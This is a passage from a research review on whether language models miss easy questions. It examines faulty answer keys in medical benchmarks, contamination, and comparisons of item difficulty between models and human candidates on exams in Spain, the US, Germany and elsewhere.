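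Doubtful questions are much more common among those that a strong model misses. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gave clinicians 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which a version of GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. The clinicians matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither of the two clinicians who answered matched it. Some disagreements may reflect hard questions instead of wrong keys, or differences in local practice, since most of the clinicians worked in the UK and MedQA's questions follow the US exam.

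Newer models' misses also cluster on questions with doubtful answer keys. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the twelve, judged 65 of the 107 answer keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. But no clinician checked these judgements, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping web data can share a mistake, so Claude Opus 5.5 could make the same mistake as the twelve and fault a correct key.

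Tests that resemble clinical work more closely can have worse answer keys than the exams. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), which asks questions about hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 answer records and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits a set of medical calculations. One fault was that the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a basic measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. A model that added up the scale correctly would have appeared to fail a basic task that matters for safety.

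### Failures that remain after cleaning

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, mostly outside medicine, to find out whether models' last few errors were real mistakes or came from faulty questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The method cannot catch a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key.

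The table shows three of the benchmarks. The last two columns give the average number of errors per model.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions removed | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic word problems | 27 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 26 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

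About three-quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP came from faults in the test, while nearly all of those on Winograd WSC were real mistakes by the models. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and the model has to say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, got this wrong.

The best models still made a few mistakes on the cleaned sets. OpenAI's o1 missed 2 of 274 GSM8K questions and 5 of 195 in Winograd WSC, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three in each. These are real failures on simple tasks, but they don't show that models do worse on these than on hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, made no errors on the easiest arithmetic set but missed 21 of 268 high-school maths questions.

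Vendrow and colleagues then looked for patterns in the failures and generated new questions to test them. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses would be needed to carry 4,422 students. It correctly calculated 737, then added a bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". On similar problems where the answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models chose the first event more than 85% of the time. One unlucky run or one wrong answer key could not explain failures that recur across many new questions. All of these models now have successors, but the method would work equally well for questions about drug doses or emergency symptoms.

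Automatic grading can also make a model appear to fail simple tasks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a GSM8K question about the cost of popsicles and ice cream bars, where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They also report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. The required answer format matters in tests of triage too.

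### Memorised hard questions

Contamination means a model's training data included questions from the test, often with the answers. It can raise the model's score on hard questions above its score on easier ones, without lowering the score on the easier ones.

Suppose the language model in the first example had memorised 50 of the 100 hard items. It would get those right along with 70% of the other 50, for a total of 85, and would still miss three easy items. With the item difficulties unchanged, the Rasch model would estimate a higher ability and predict only 1.4 easy misses. The language model would seem to miss about twice as many easy items as it should, although it knows the basics as well as before. On a test this short, the excess could be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 items of each kind, it would miss 30 easy items against a prediction of 14, and would look like a clear case of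 non-monotonic failure.

Companies seldom disclose their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination, such as agreement with wrong answer keys. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on the faulty MMLU questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, which may mean that the models had learned the keys. The same issue affects Darwin's perfect score on MedQA. If 2.9% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would lose about 37 of the 1,273 marks. Either OpenEvidence used a corrected version of the test, or the physicians were mistaken about those keys, or Darwin gave answers that physicians consider wrong.

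Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. The best models reproduced about a quarter of the questions closely enough for another model to classify them as matches. On average, the twelve models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, and distinctive options can reveal the question.

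Each company's larger model correctly answered some questions that its smaller model missed, and these questions are likely to be harder than average. The larger models reconstructed them less often than other questions, by 6.5 percentage points on average. So memorisation, as far as this check can detect it, does not seem to explain most of the larger models' extra successes.

Confidential questions, like those in Zheng and colleagues' bank, are less likely to have leaked into training data and created false gaps. But outside clinicians can't check the answer keys, so false gaps caused by wrong keys are harder to rule out.

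### Questions that a filter would delete

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Truong and colleagues use statistics to choose which ones experts should review first. They start from the common practice of summarising a language model by its total score. If that total captures all the information in the answers about ability, the Rasch model must hold, and stronger language models must be more likely to answer each question correctly. Correct answers to any two questions should then be positively correlated, so a question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest may be faulty.

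Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method flagged as most suspect in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%) but not in the other 8. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed MedQA and two medical subjects from MMLU. They found missing images, vague wording and answers marked correct that contradicted basic physiology, including one that blood lactate falls during intense exercise.

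Such a filter flags questions that strong models miss and weaker models answer correctly. A real gap in the strong models would produce the same pattern. Deleting flagged questions automatically could therefore remove evidence of the gap and make the strong models look safer than they are.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 medical exam questions to 80 models. Fifteen questions were fairly hard and had negative discrimination, meaning that more able models were less likely to answer them correctly. One, about "rapid prototyping", had a discrimination of −0.342 and a difficulty of 0.77. These values give a model with an ability of 2.4, about GPT-5's average, a 36% chance of answering correctly, compared with 65% for a model with an ability of −1. The question was at fault, because imprecise options had undermined an "all of the above" answer.

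Luo and colleagues propose that experts check each such question before anyone draws a conclusion about the models. Flawed questions would be removed, and sound ones would be used to test whether strong models share a systematic error, such as overthinking simple questions. They do not report how many of the fifteen questions were sound, so their study does not confirm any real gaps.

A valid question can also fail the filter because it measures something other than general knowledge. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that negative correlations can arise among valid questions when a benchmark measures several abilities. For example, when the correct answer is to send a patient to hospital, a model's result might depend more on its caution than on its knowledge.

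The filter has the opposite weakness when every model misses the same question, because it relies, like factor analysis, on differences between models. It could not flag the 107 questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed. Only people with medical knowledge can tell which of those questions have faulty answer keys and which ones the models actually got wrong.

Clinicians also disagree about which questions are faulty, so the number removed depends on how their votes are combined. In Google's review of MedQA, requiring a unanimous vote removed about 7% of the questions, while a majority vote removed up to 20.9%. Under the majority rule, two physicians out of three could remove a safety-critical question that the third considered sound.

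## Does accuracy fall with difficulty outside medicine?

Outside medicine, most studies find that models do worse as questions get harder, but several also find easy questions that strong models miss. Their results differ partly because they define "easy" differently. Some measure difficulty by people's answers, as facility does, while others use people's expectations, models' own ratings or the structure of the task.

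### Two results from 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city near another city, answered science questions and transformed information, for example by turning a patient's notes into an alphabetical list of prescribed drugs. To compare difficulty across the five tasks, the researchers asked people how hard they expected sample questions to be and converted the replies into a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail. The three-letter anagram "efe" scored about 18, and the sum of 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

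Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but models made errors on even the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the easiest level of any task, after allowing for guessing. GPT-4 was the one exception to this general pattern, with almost perfect accuracy on easy science questions. People who checked the models' answers reliably spotted errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

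The comparison between GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 is more relevant, because errors on easy questions alone are not non-monotonic failure. GPT-4 did better mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. In the Rasch model, higher ability also raises accuracy on easy questions, unless that accuracy is already close to 100%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have missed more easy questions than one would expect from its progress on hard ones.

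All of these models are several generations old, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of similar failures by newer models, including the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the failures were.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024). They gave 19 models 732 pairs of problems in maths, coding and following instructions. Solving the hard problem in each pair takes everything the easy one takes, plus something more. For example, the easy problem is to count the bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one is to count the windows in those bedrooms, given that each bedroom has two.

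Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem in a pair, given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency = Σ (P_easy × P_hard) / Σ P_hard

P_easy and P_hard are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard problems in a pair, estimated by asking each question repeatedly, and the sums run over all pairs. Suppose a model solves the hard problems in two pairs 90% and 10% of the time. If it solves their easy partners 100% and 60% of the time, respectively, its consistency is 96%. If it solves them 60% and 100% of the time instead, its consistency is only 64%, although its average accuracy on easy problems is still 80%.

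GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, an average of 92.2% across the three subjects, which means it missed the easy problem 7.8% of the time after solving its hard partner. It missed 11.4% of easy problems overall, so it was more likely to solve an easy problem when it had solved the hard one. The same was true of all 19 models, and every model was more accurate on easy problems than on hard ones in all three subjects.

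A consistency of 92.2% could come from occasional slips spread evenly over the easy problems, which any test-taker might make. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared each score with what a model of the same accuracy could achieve. In coding, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 85.5% if its success on easy problems had been unrelated to its success on their hard partners, and 93.0% if every easy problem had been easier than its partner by the same margin. It scored 88.1%, about a third of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, scored more than four-fifths of the way between its two limits. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes on easy coding problems than Llama 2 70B, but its mistakes were less closely related to which hard problems it could solve.

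There were no human results for comparison. Some of the misses may also be faults in the test, since the easy maths problems came from GSM8K, and about half of the apparent errors on it disappeared when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned it. Any memorised answers would have had the opposite effect, making the models look more consistent than they were, because the easy problems came from public benchmarks and the hard ones were new.

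A later paper, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), found a clearer reversal using *UnPuzzles*, a dataset of well-known maths and logic puzzles changed so that the answers became trivial. Leading models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic. Their mistakes often looked like memorised solutions to the original puzzles. Models can therefore do worse on an easier question when it resembles a famous hard one, but most easy questions have no famous hard version.

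### Difficulty measured from people's answers

In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players use seven given letters to make words of at least four letters that include the centre letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave 58 of these puzzles to seven models in 39 configurations that varied how long the models could think or write. They compared the results with those of 10,000 players per puzzle.

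Models tended to miss the words that people missed, but the rank correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42. Some words that more than 80% of players found were almost always missing from the models' lists. For example, 91.1% of players found "data", but the model configurations missed it 93.8% of the time. For "loll", the figures were 83.4% and 98.3%.

These miss rates combine strong and weak models. Thirty of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, and the best of them found only about 23% of all answers, compared with 68% for the best configuration of GPT-5-mini. But weak models can't account for the whole result. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so there were 195 attempts to find it, and a miss rate of 93.8% means that 12 succeeded. Even if all 12 successes came from GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, those two models found the word in at most 12 of their 45 attempts. For "loll", they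 succeeded in at most 2 of 27.

The comparison still favours people because players could use hints, and regular players see the same words repeatedly ("loll" was an answer in three of the 58 puzzles). "Data" and "loll" are also extreme cases from a list of about 2,000 words. A model that left "data" off its list would almost certainly have recognised it as a word if asked, so the failure was in producing the word under an unusual constraint.

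Difficulty for people matched difficulty for models more closely on a set of Dutch word puzzles. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues that point to different meanings of one word. The clues in one puzzle describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer, and the answer is "advocaat". The table shows the percentage of puzzles that models solved, grouped by how many of the three human answers were right.

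| Model | None right (43 puzzles) | One right (47) | Two right (53) | All three right (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 31.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

In all three rows, accuracy rises steadily as the puzzles get easier for people. The pattern was less regular for some of the small models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved and missed 4.7% of those that all three solved, which can happen by chance alone.

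Models can also miss questions that people get right, and vice versa. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares them on questions about images. Gemini-3.8-Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while some other models missed about 300. Every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people got wrong, so Gemini-3.8-Flash was right where people were wrong more often than the reverse. Some of the human errors may reflect doubtful questions, because participants agreed on only 70% of the questions they missed, compared with 88% of those that both they and the models got right.

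### Difficulty judged by markers or by the models themselves

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers to ten questions. Hardy treated a question as easy to mark if human markers gave similar scores, and asked whether models' marks agreed better with people's on those questions.

There was no detectable relationship. The estimated effect was 0.00 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.28), and some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models. But ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Human markers may also disagree because the marking scheme is vague, rather than because the task demands more skill. The result also concerns how hard the answers were to mark, which can be quite different from how hard the children found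 the questions.

If models could predict which questions they were likely to get wrong, they could warn users. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how well 38 models can do this on 60 graduate-level economics problems. In a separate request, each model rated every problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings had only a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.185). They identified the hardest problems but otherwise did little to predict which ones a model would solve. Accuracy was 66.6% on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest, 67.7% on the next quarter, 59.4% on the third and 38.1% on the quarter they rated hardest.

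Akimitsu also added a passage of irrelevant information to each problem. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the quarter of problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they had rated hardest. The second drop was smaller partly because models had solved fewer of the hardest problems to begin with. With the extra passage, models did no better on the easiest-rated quarter (49.0%) than on the third quarter (49.1%), though they still did worst on the hardest-rated quarter (32.0%). None of these problems was basic by human standards, but the result suggests that a model's judgment that a question is routine is a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly.

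### Difficulty built into the task

Accuracy falls most regularly with difficulty when harder questions require more of the same work. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models whether a grammar, a set of rules for combining symbols, could produce a given string. The strings had up to 50 symbols, and the largest grammars had nearly 500 such rules. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings. As the grammars approached full size, all eight fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4% over the whole benchmark. The models also mostly agreed on which items were hard, even among items of similar size.

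A model that increasingly favors one answer can also seem to do better on harder problems. In this test, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano answered "yes" more often as strings got longer, until they said it to nearly every string of 50 symbols. Their accuracy would therefore appear to rise with length if it were measured only on strings where "yes" was correct. Petty and colleagues avoided this by giving equal weight to strings the grammar could produce and strings it could not.

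Accuracy also falls as sentences become more deeply nested. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. On the easiest questions about plausible sentences, accuracy without a reasoning step fell from 99.2% at the first level of nesting to 84.1% at the third. Reasoning helped greatly on complex sentences, raising Claude's accuracy on hard questions about plausible sentences from 18.0% to 58.8% at the sixth level. But it could hurt on simple ones. At the first level, it lowered accuracy on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%.

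In tests like these, hard items require more of the same skill as easy ones, so accuracy should fall with difficulty even if the model has large gaps elsewhere. Medical exams cover thousands of facts that depend on one another much less. A model can learn to diagnose a rare tumour without learning how often arthritis patients should take methotrexate, so a steady decline on RELIC is weak evidence about whether its medical knowledge has gaps.

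### Do newer models miss fewer easy questions?

The table sets out what "easy" means in each test and whether accuracy falls as questions get harder.

| Test | What makes an item easy | Does accuracy fall with difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, anagrams and three other tasks | People expect to succeed | Yes, but errors remain at the easy end |
| Paired problems | It needs only part of what its partner needs | Yes, on average |
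| Simplified puzzles | Researchers made a famous puzzle trivial | No, models do worse on the easy versions |
| Spelling Bee | Most players find the word | Yes, but with striking exceptions |
| Dutch word puzzles | All three people solve it | Yes |
| Marking short answers | Human markers agree | No detectable relationship |
| Graduate economics | The model rates it as easy | Mainly on the hardest-rated problems |
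| Grammars and nested sentences | It has fewer rules, symbols or nested clauses | Yes |

The Dutch puzzles offer the best comparison over time, because older and newer models answered the same puzzles and difficulty is measured by how many of three people solved each one. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, a gap of about 20 months, the error rate on puzzles that all three people solved fell by nearly four-fifths, from 21.9% to 4.7%. On puzzles that nobody solved, it fell by about three-fifths, from 68.2% to 27.5%.

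This is close to what a single ability level would predict. If the Rasch model holds, a gain in ability that lifts accuracy on the hardest group from 31.8% to 72.5% should lift it on the easiest group from 78.1% to about 95.3%, which is what Sol scored. The match is this close partly by luck, because the groups are small and the calculation treats every puzzle in a group as equally hard. Sol did somewhat better than predicted in the two middle groups. Still, these results don't show the pattern in the *Nature* study, where GPT-4 improved on hard questions without a clear gain on easy ones.

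Without reasoning, Sol missed 12.6% of the easiest puzzles, so reasoning accounts for a little under half of the improvement on them. Yang and colleagues' older results also suggest that models miss easy problems less often as they improve. Average consistency ranged from 51.0% for Baichuan2-7B, the lowest-scoring model, to 92.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, although a few stronger models were less consistent than weaker ones. The simplified puzzles are the main exception to this trend, because the reasoning models that failed them were among the strongest of their time.

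Sol still misses fewer than three of the 57 easiest Dutch puzzles, too few to distinguish a stable gap from chance. The answer key also caused some apparent errors before van Noord and Voors corrected it. They checked 28 answers from one run of Sol that the original key had marked wrong and found that three fitted all three clues.

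## On health-profession exams, do models miss what candidates find easy?

The newest model did best on the Dutch word puzzles that people found easiest, but its medical knowledge could be more uneven. Health-profession exams allow a direct comparison between models and people because hundreds or thousands of candidates answer each question.

Such a comparison can show that the order of difficulty differs between models and candidates, or that models miss items that nearly all candidates get right. The order can differ even when a model gets every easy item right, for example if it also correctly answers half of the items that most candidates miss.

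### Twelve configurations on four Spanish exams

The most detailed recent data come from Spain's specialty-training exams of January 2026. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They tested each of these six setups with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt, and ran each of the 12 resulting configurations on the exams once.

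The researchers compared each item's facility with its "machine facility", the share of the 12 configurations that answered it correctly. They calculated facility only from candidates who gave an answer, because the exams deduct a point for a wrong answer and let candidates leave items blank. On the 828 items with complete data, facility averaged 62.5% and machine facility 93.2%.

The rank correlation between item difficulty for models and for candidates was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship. It ranged from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology. Some mismatch is unavoidable when scores are this high. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the items correctly, so those items tie as the easiest for models, even if candidates found some much harder than others.

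### What extra ability alone would predict

To see how much of the mismatch this ceiling could explain, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated models that differed from candidates only by having higher ability. They used the Rasch formula, with each item's difficulty taken from the candidates' results. They gave every simulated configuration the same increase in ability, chosen so that average accuracy matched the real panel's.

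In the Rasch model, a uniform advantage multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount on every item. Here that amount is roughly eight, since candidates' average odds were about 1.7 to 1 and the panel's about 13.7 to 1. By this rough calculation, each configuration would have about an 84% chance of correctly answering an item that 40% of candidates get right, and a 97% chance on an item that 80% get right.

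Across 2,000 simulations the expected correlation was 0.63, and none produced a value as low as the observed 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 items that every configuration would answer correctly but fewer than half of candidates would, whereas the real exams had 147. Adding discrimination or guessing to the formula did not change the conclusion. Many items that were hard for candidates therefore seem to have been easier for the models than extra ability alone would explain.

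The size of the difference is less certain because the configurations were closely related, and half were versions of GPT-5.2. Related configurations tend to miss the same items, which leaves more items that all 12 get right. The published figures suggest that the simulation did not fully allow for this. At least 217 items had a facility below 50%, made up of the 147 just mentioned and another 70 where the candidates' most popular choice was wrong. If only 51 of those 217 had perfect machine scores in a typical simulation, at least 166 had one or more errors. The real panel made errors on only 160 items of any difficulty. Some of the gap between 51 and 147, and between 0.63 and 0.40, may therefore come from similar models missing the same items.

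Memorisation could also explain some of the success on hard items. The exams were new, but Spanish exams repeat topics, and the researchers did not test whether the models had seen similar questions in training. They did check whether the models might be using clues in how the items were written. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, against 25% for guessing, but they found no clear sign that the models' success depended on such clues.

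Models also had trouble with many of the items that mislead candidates. On 147 items, the candidates' most common choice was a wrong option (the earlier group also happens to have 147 items, but only 77 are in both). Candidates averaged 24.4% on these items. The panel averaged 79.5% on them and 96.2% on the rest, so fewer than a fifth of the items produced more than half of its 672 errors. When models chose a wrong option, it was the candidates' favourite wrong option 63.7% of the time. If the models had chosen among the wrong options in the same proportions as candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%.

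### The easy end of the Spanish exams

Machine facility, the proportion of model answers that were correct, was at least 0.50 on every item that at least 80% of candidates answered correctly. It rose from 0.72 on the tenth of items candidates found hardest to 1.00 on the tenth they found easiest. Both results count against the claim that models miss what people find easy, but the second is much stronger evidence.

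Extra ability alone would predict the empty category. If each of the 12 configurations has a 97% chance of answering an item correctly, seven or more will almost never miss it together. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found the same empty category in their simulation and treat it as a ceiling effect. The threshold also hides any gap confined to one company's models. If all six GPT-5.2 configurations had missed an easy item and all six Claude configurations had answered it correctly, machine facility would have been exactly 50%, which is not below the threshold.

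The result for the easiest tenth doesn't have this weakness. It covers about 83 items and nearly 1,000 answers, and the standard deviation of machine facility was 0.00. A single wrong answer would have raised it to 0.01, so no configuration missed any of these items, not even Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored only about 85% overall. If candidates averaged 95% on these items, a Rasch calculation like the one above would predict about one miss for Haiku in each run.

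A perfect score on 83 items doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that missed 3.5% of such items would still get all 83 right about one time in 20. The study also ran each configuration only once, so it can't show whether a model that answered an item correctly would do so every time.

The comparison excludes ten nursing items, which had no usable candidate data, and one psychology item. The best configuration answered 794 of the 828 included items correctly but only one of the 11 excluded items. One of the Claude configurations gave no readable answer to any of the 11. This looks more like a problem with the data than a gap in nursing knowledge, but without candidate results nobody can tell whether the items were easy.

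Scores on the nursing and pharmacy exams also understate the models' ability, because the researchers gave the models the text of image questions without the images. Accuracy on those questions was 71.2%, and they account for about 83 of the panel's 672 errors. A candidate who can see the picture may find such a question easy.

### Were any of the errors dangerous?

The exam data don't mark which items are safety-critical, whereas Japan's medical licensing exam treats some answers as prohibited. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore had language models review 253 wrong answers from four of the configurations. The reviewers flagged an answer as potentially dangerous if following it instead of the official answer could plausibly harm a patient. Claude Opus flagged 16 of the 253 (6.3%), and Claude Sonnet flagged 27 of the 231 it also reviewed (11.7%).

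These figures can't be read as a rate of dangerous errors. The two reviewers agreed only modestly on which answers were dangerous, with a kappa of 0.38. Both reviewers were Claude models, as were three of the four configurations they reviewed. No clinician checked the labels, and the instructions were written for a physician although most of the errors came from the other three professions. The researchers call for review by clinicians from each profession before anyone draws conclusions about safety.

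The audit also lacks two comparisons needed to support the claim about basic safety knowledge. It covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show what share of all the items would have been dangerous to miss. If that share were 20%, a rate of 6.3% among the errors would mean models do better on dangerous items than on others. The study also doesn't report how many candidates answered the flagged items correctly, so each of the 16 could be an item that most candidates missed too.

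### The "curse of knowledge" on the US licensing exam

Reports that language models have a "curse of knowledge" about difficulty go back to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The phrase normally describes experts who can't imagine not knowing something. In the paper, it means that items students struggle with are often trivial for models, which can't convincingly imitate a weaker student even when told to.

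They gave 21 models 667 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students. They then estimated each item's difficulty for models with the Rasch formula. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.134, well below the 0.304 to 0.386 they found on three exams in English and mathematics.

For 70.4% of the items in the hardest third for students, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. The easiest third contained no item that most models missed. This matches the pattern in Spain, and the absence of such items is again weak evidence, because individual models could miss easy items without most of them missing the same one.

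Student difficulty also had little effect on the models' results. Since 75.6% of all the items met the 90% threshold, about 78% of those outside the hardest third must have met it, not much more than the 70.4% of the hardest third that did. So roughly a fifth of the easy and medium items were each missed by at least three of the 21 models. The panel included very weak models such as Llama 2 7B, which could account for many of those misses. Some apparent misses may also be answers that the scoring program couldn't read, since OpenAI's o4-mini scored 78.0%, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 89.1%.

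### Why right-or-wrong answers understate the agreement

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees* helps explain correlations as low as 0.134. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, items from the USMLE and from the PANCE, the US certifying exam for physician assistants. They compared how difficult each item was for candidates with whether a model answered it correctly, and with the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

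The strength of the correlation between candidate difficulty and models' right-or-wrong answers ranged from 0.078 to 0.270 on the USMLE and from 0.082 to 0.269 on the PANCE. The models' probabilities usually correlated more strongly with difficulty, at up to 0.327 on the USMLE and 0.386 on the PANCE. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation on the PANCE was 0.135 with right-or-wrong answers and 0.386 with probabilities. The model was less confident on items that candidates found hard, even though it often chose the right option.

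Xiong and colleagues point out that when a model gets nearly every item right, its results vary too little to separate easy items from hard ones. A weak correlation for such a model therefore doesn't mean that item difficulty for the model is unrelated to item difficulty for candidates. But a correlation of 0.386 is far from full agreement, so near-perfect scores probably aren't the whole explanation.

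### Other exams

The table shows how accuracy changed with difficulty for candidates in the studies that report it as a percentage.

| Exam | Models | Items easy for candidates | Items hard for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Spanish specialty exams | 12 configurations | 100% (easiest tenth) | 72% (hardest tenth) |
| German medical exam | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% (easiest of five levels) | 81.3% (hardest level) |
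| German medical exam | GPT-5 Instant | 98.9% (easiest of five levels) | 78.1% (hardest level) |
| Polish anaesthesiology exam | Average of all models | 87.4% (at least half answered correctly) | 66.3% (fewer than half did) |
| Multiple sclerosis course | GPT-4o | 81.8% (at least 80% answered correctly) | 3 of 5 items (fewer than half did) |

The German results come from *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT (GPT-5)* (Kirchberger, 2026), which used all 316 items of an autumn 2024 exam. The difficulty levels are based on how tens of thousands of students did on a study platform. The two models each missed 27 items, but only 16 of those items were the same, so models with identical scores can have quite different gaps. Each model answered each item only once, and there were too few misses on the easiest level to distinguish a consistent gap from a one-off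 error.

*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* reported a correlation between how easy items were for humans and for models of 0.36 in one exam session and 0.35 in the next, close to the Spanish figure. On Japan's national medical exam, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that all four models it tested did significantly better on items students found easy than on difficult ones. Three of the four still scored above 90% on the difficult items, which suggests the effect of difficulty shrinks as models approach full marks.

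Two studies of older models fit the claim better. One, in *Education Research*, used an exam from a master's course on multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o and the students had almost equal total scores, at about 81% and 82%. On the 33 easy items, which at least 80% of students answered correctly, GPT-4o scored 81.8% and students averaged 96.3%, so GPT-4o missed six items and the average student missed about one. On the 15 medium items, GPT-4o did better than the students, with 86.7% against 70.5%.

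A single ability score would not show this pattern. If GPT-4o had the same chance as students of missing each easy item, it would miss six or more only about once in 800 runs. This figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the easy items using these same students' answers, which raises the students' average on them. The students had also taken the course and may have learned answers that an outsider would dispute. Two specialised systems in the study did better on the easy items, at about 90% each. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

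*Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* (Pohlmann, Glienke and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with final-year students in Germany on 207 orthopaedics questions, each answered by about 180 students. None of the models' results correlated with student performance (all correlations were between −0.07 and 0.07). Pohlmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models perform consistently across levels of difficulty. But a model with steady accuracy misses easy questions as often as hard ones, so unless it gets nearly everything right, it misses more easy questions than we would expect from a student with the same overall score.

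The orthopaedic result would be the strongest support for the claim if it were more reliable. The study does not report how many easy questions each model missed, and each model answered each question only once. There may also have been a problem with collecting or scoring the answers, because the reported significance test implies that Ortho GPT, a version of ChatGPT adapted to orthopaedics, got over 100 more of the 207 questions right than DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Answers marked wrong because of their format would weaken any link with difficulty, but such a fault in DeepSeek-R1's results would not explain why Ortho GPT's correlation was −0.004.

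### Do models miss the same items in the same way?

If different models share a gap, asking a second model won't reveal it. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, asked five recent models 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models answered 97.7% correctly and made no errors on 88 of the questions. Five questions received two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each of these questions were identical.

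One of the five questions was which human chromosome is the smallest. Half of the ten answers were chromosome 22, but the correct answer is 21. Geneticists numbered the chromosomes roughly from largest to smallest before they could measure them precisely, and 21 turned out to be shorter than 22. The question sounds elementary, but there are no candidate results for it, and people who learned that the numbers follow size might well make the same mistake. It therefore isn't evidence that models miss what people find easy.

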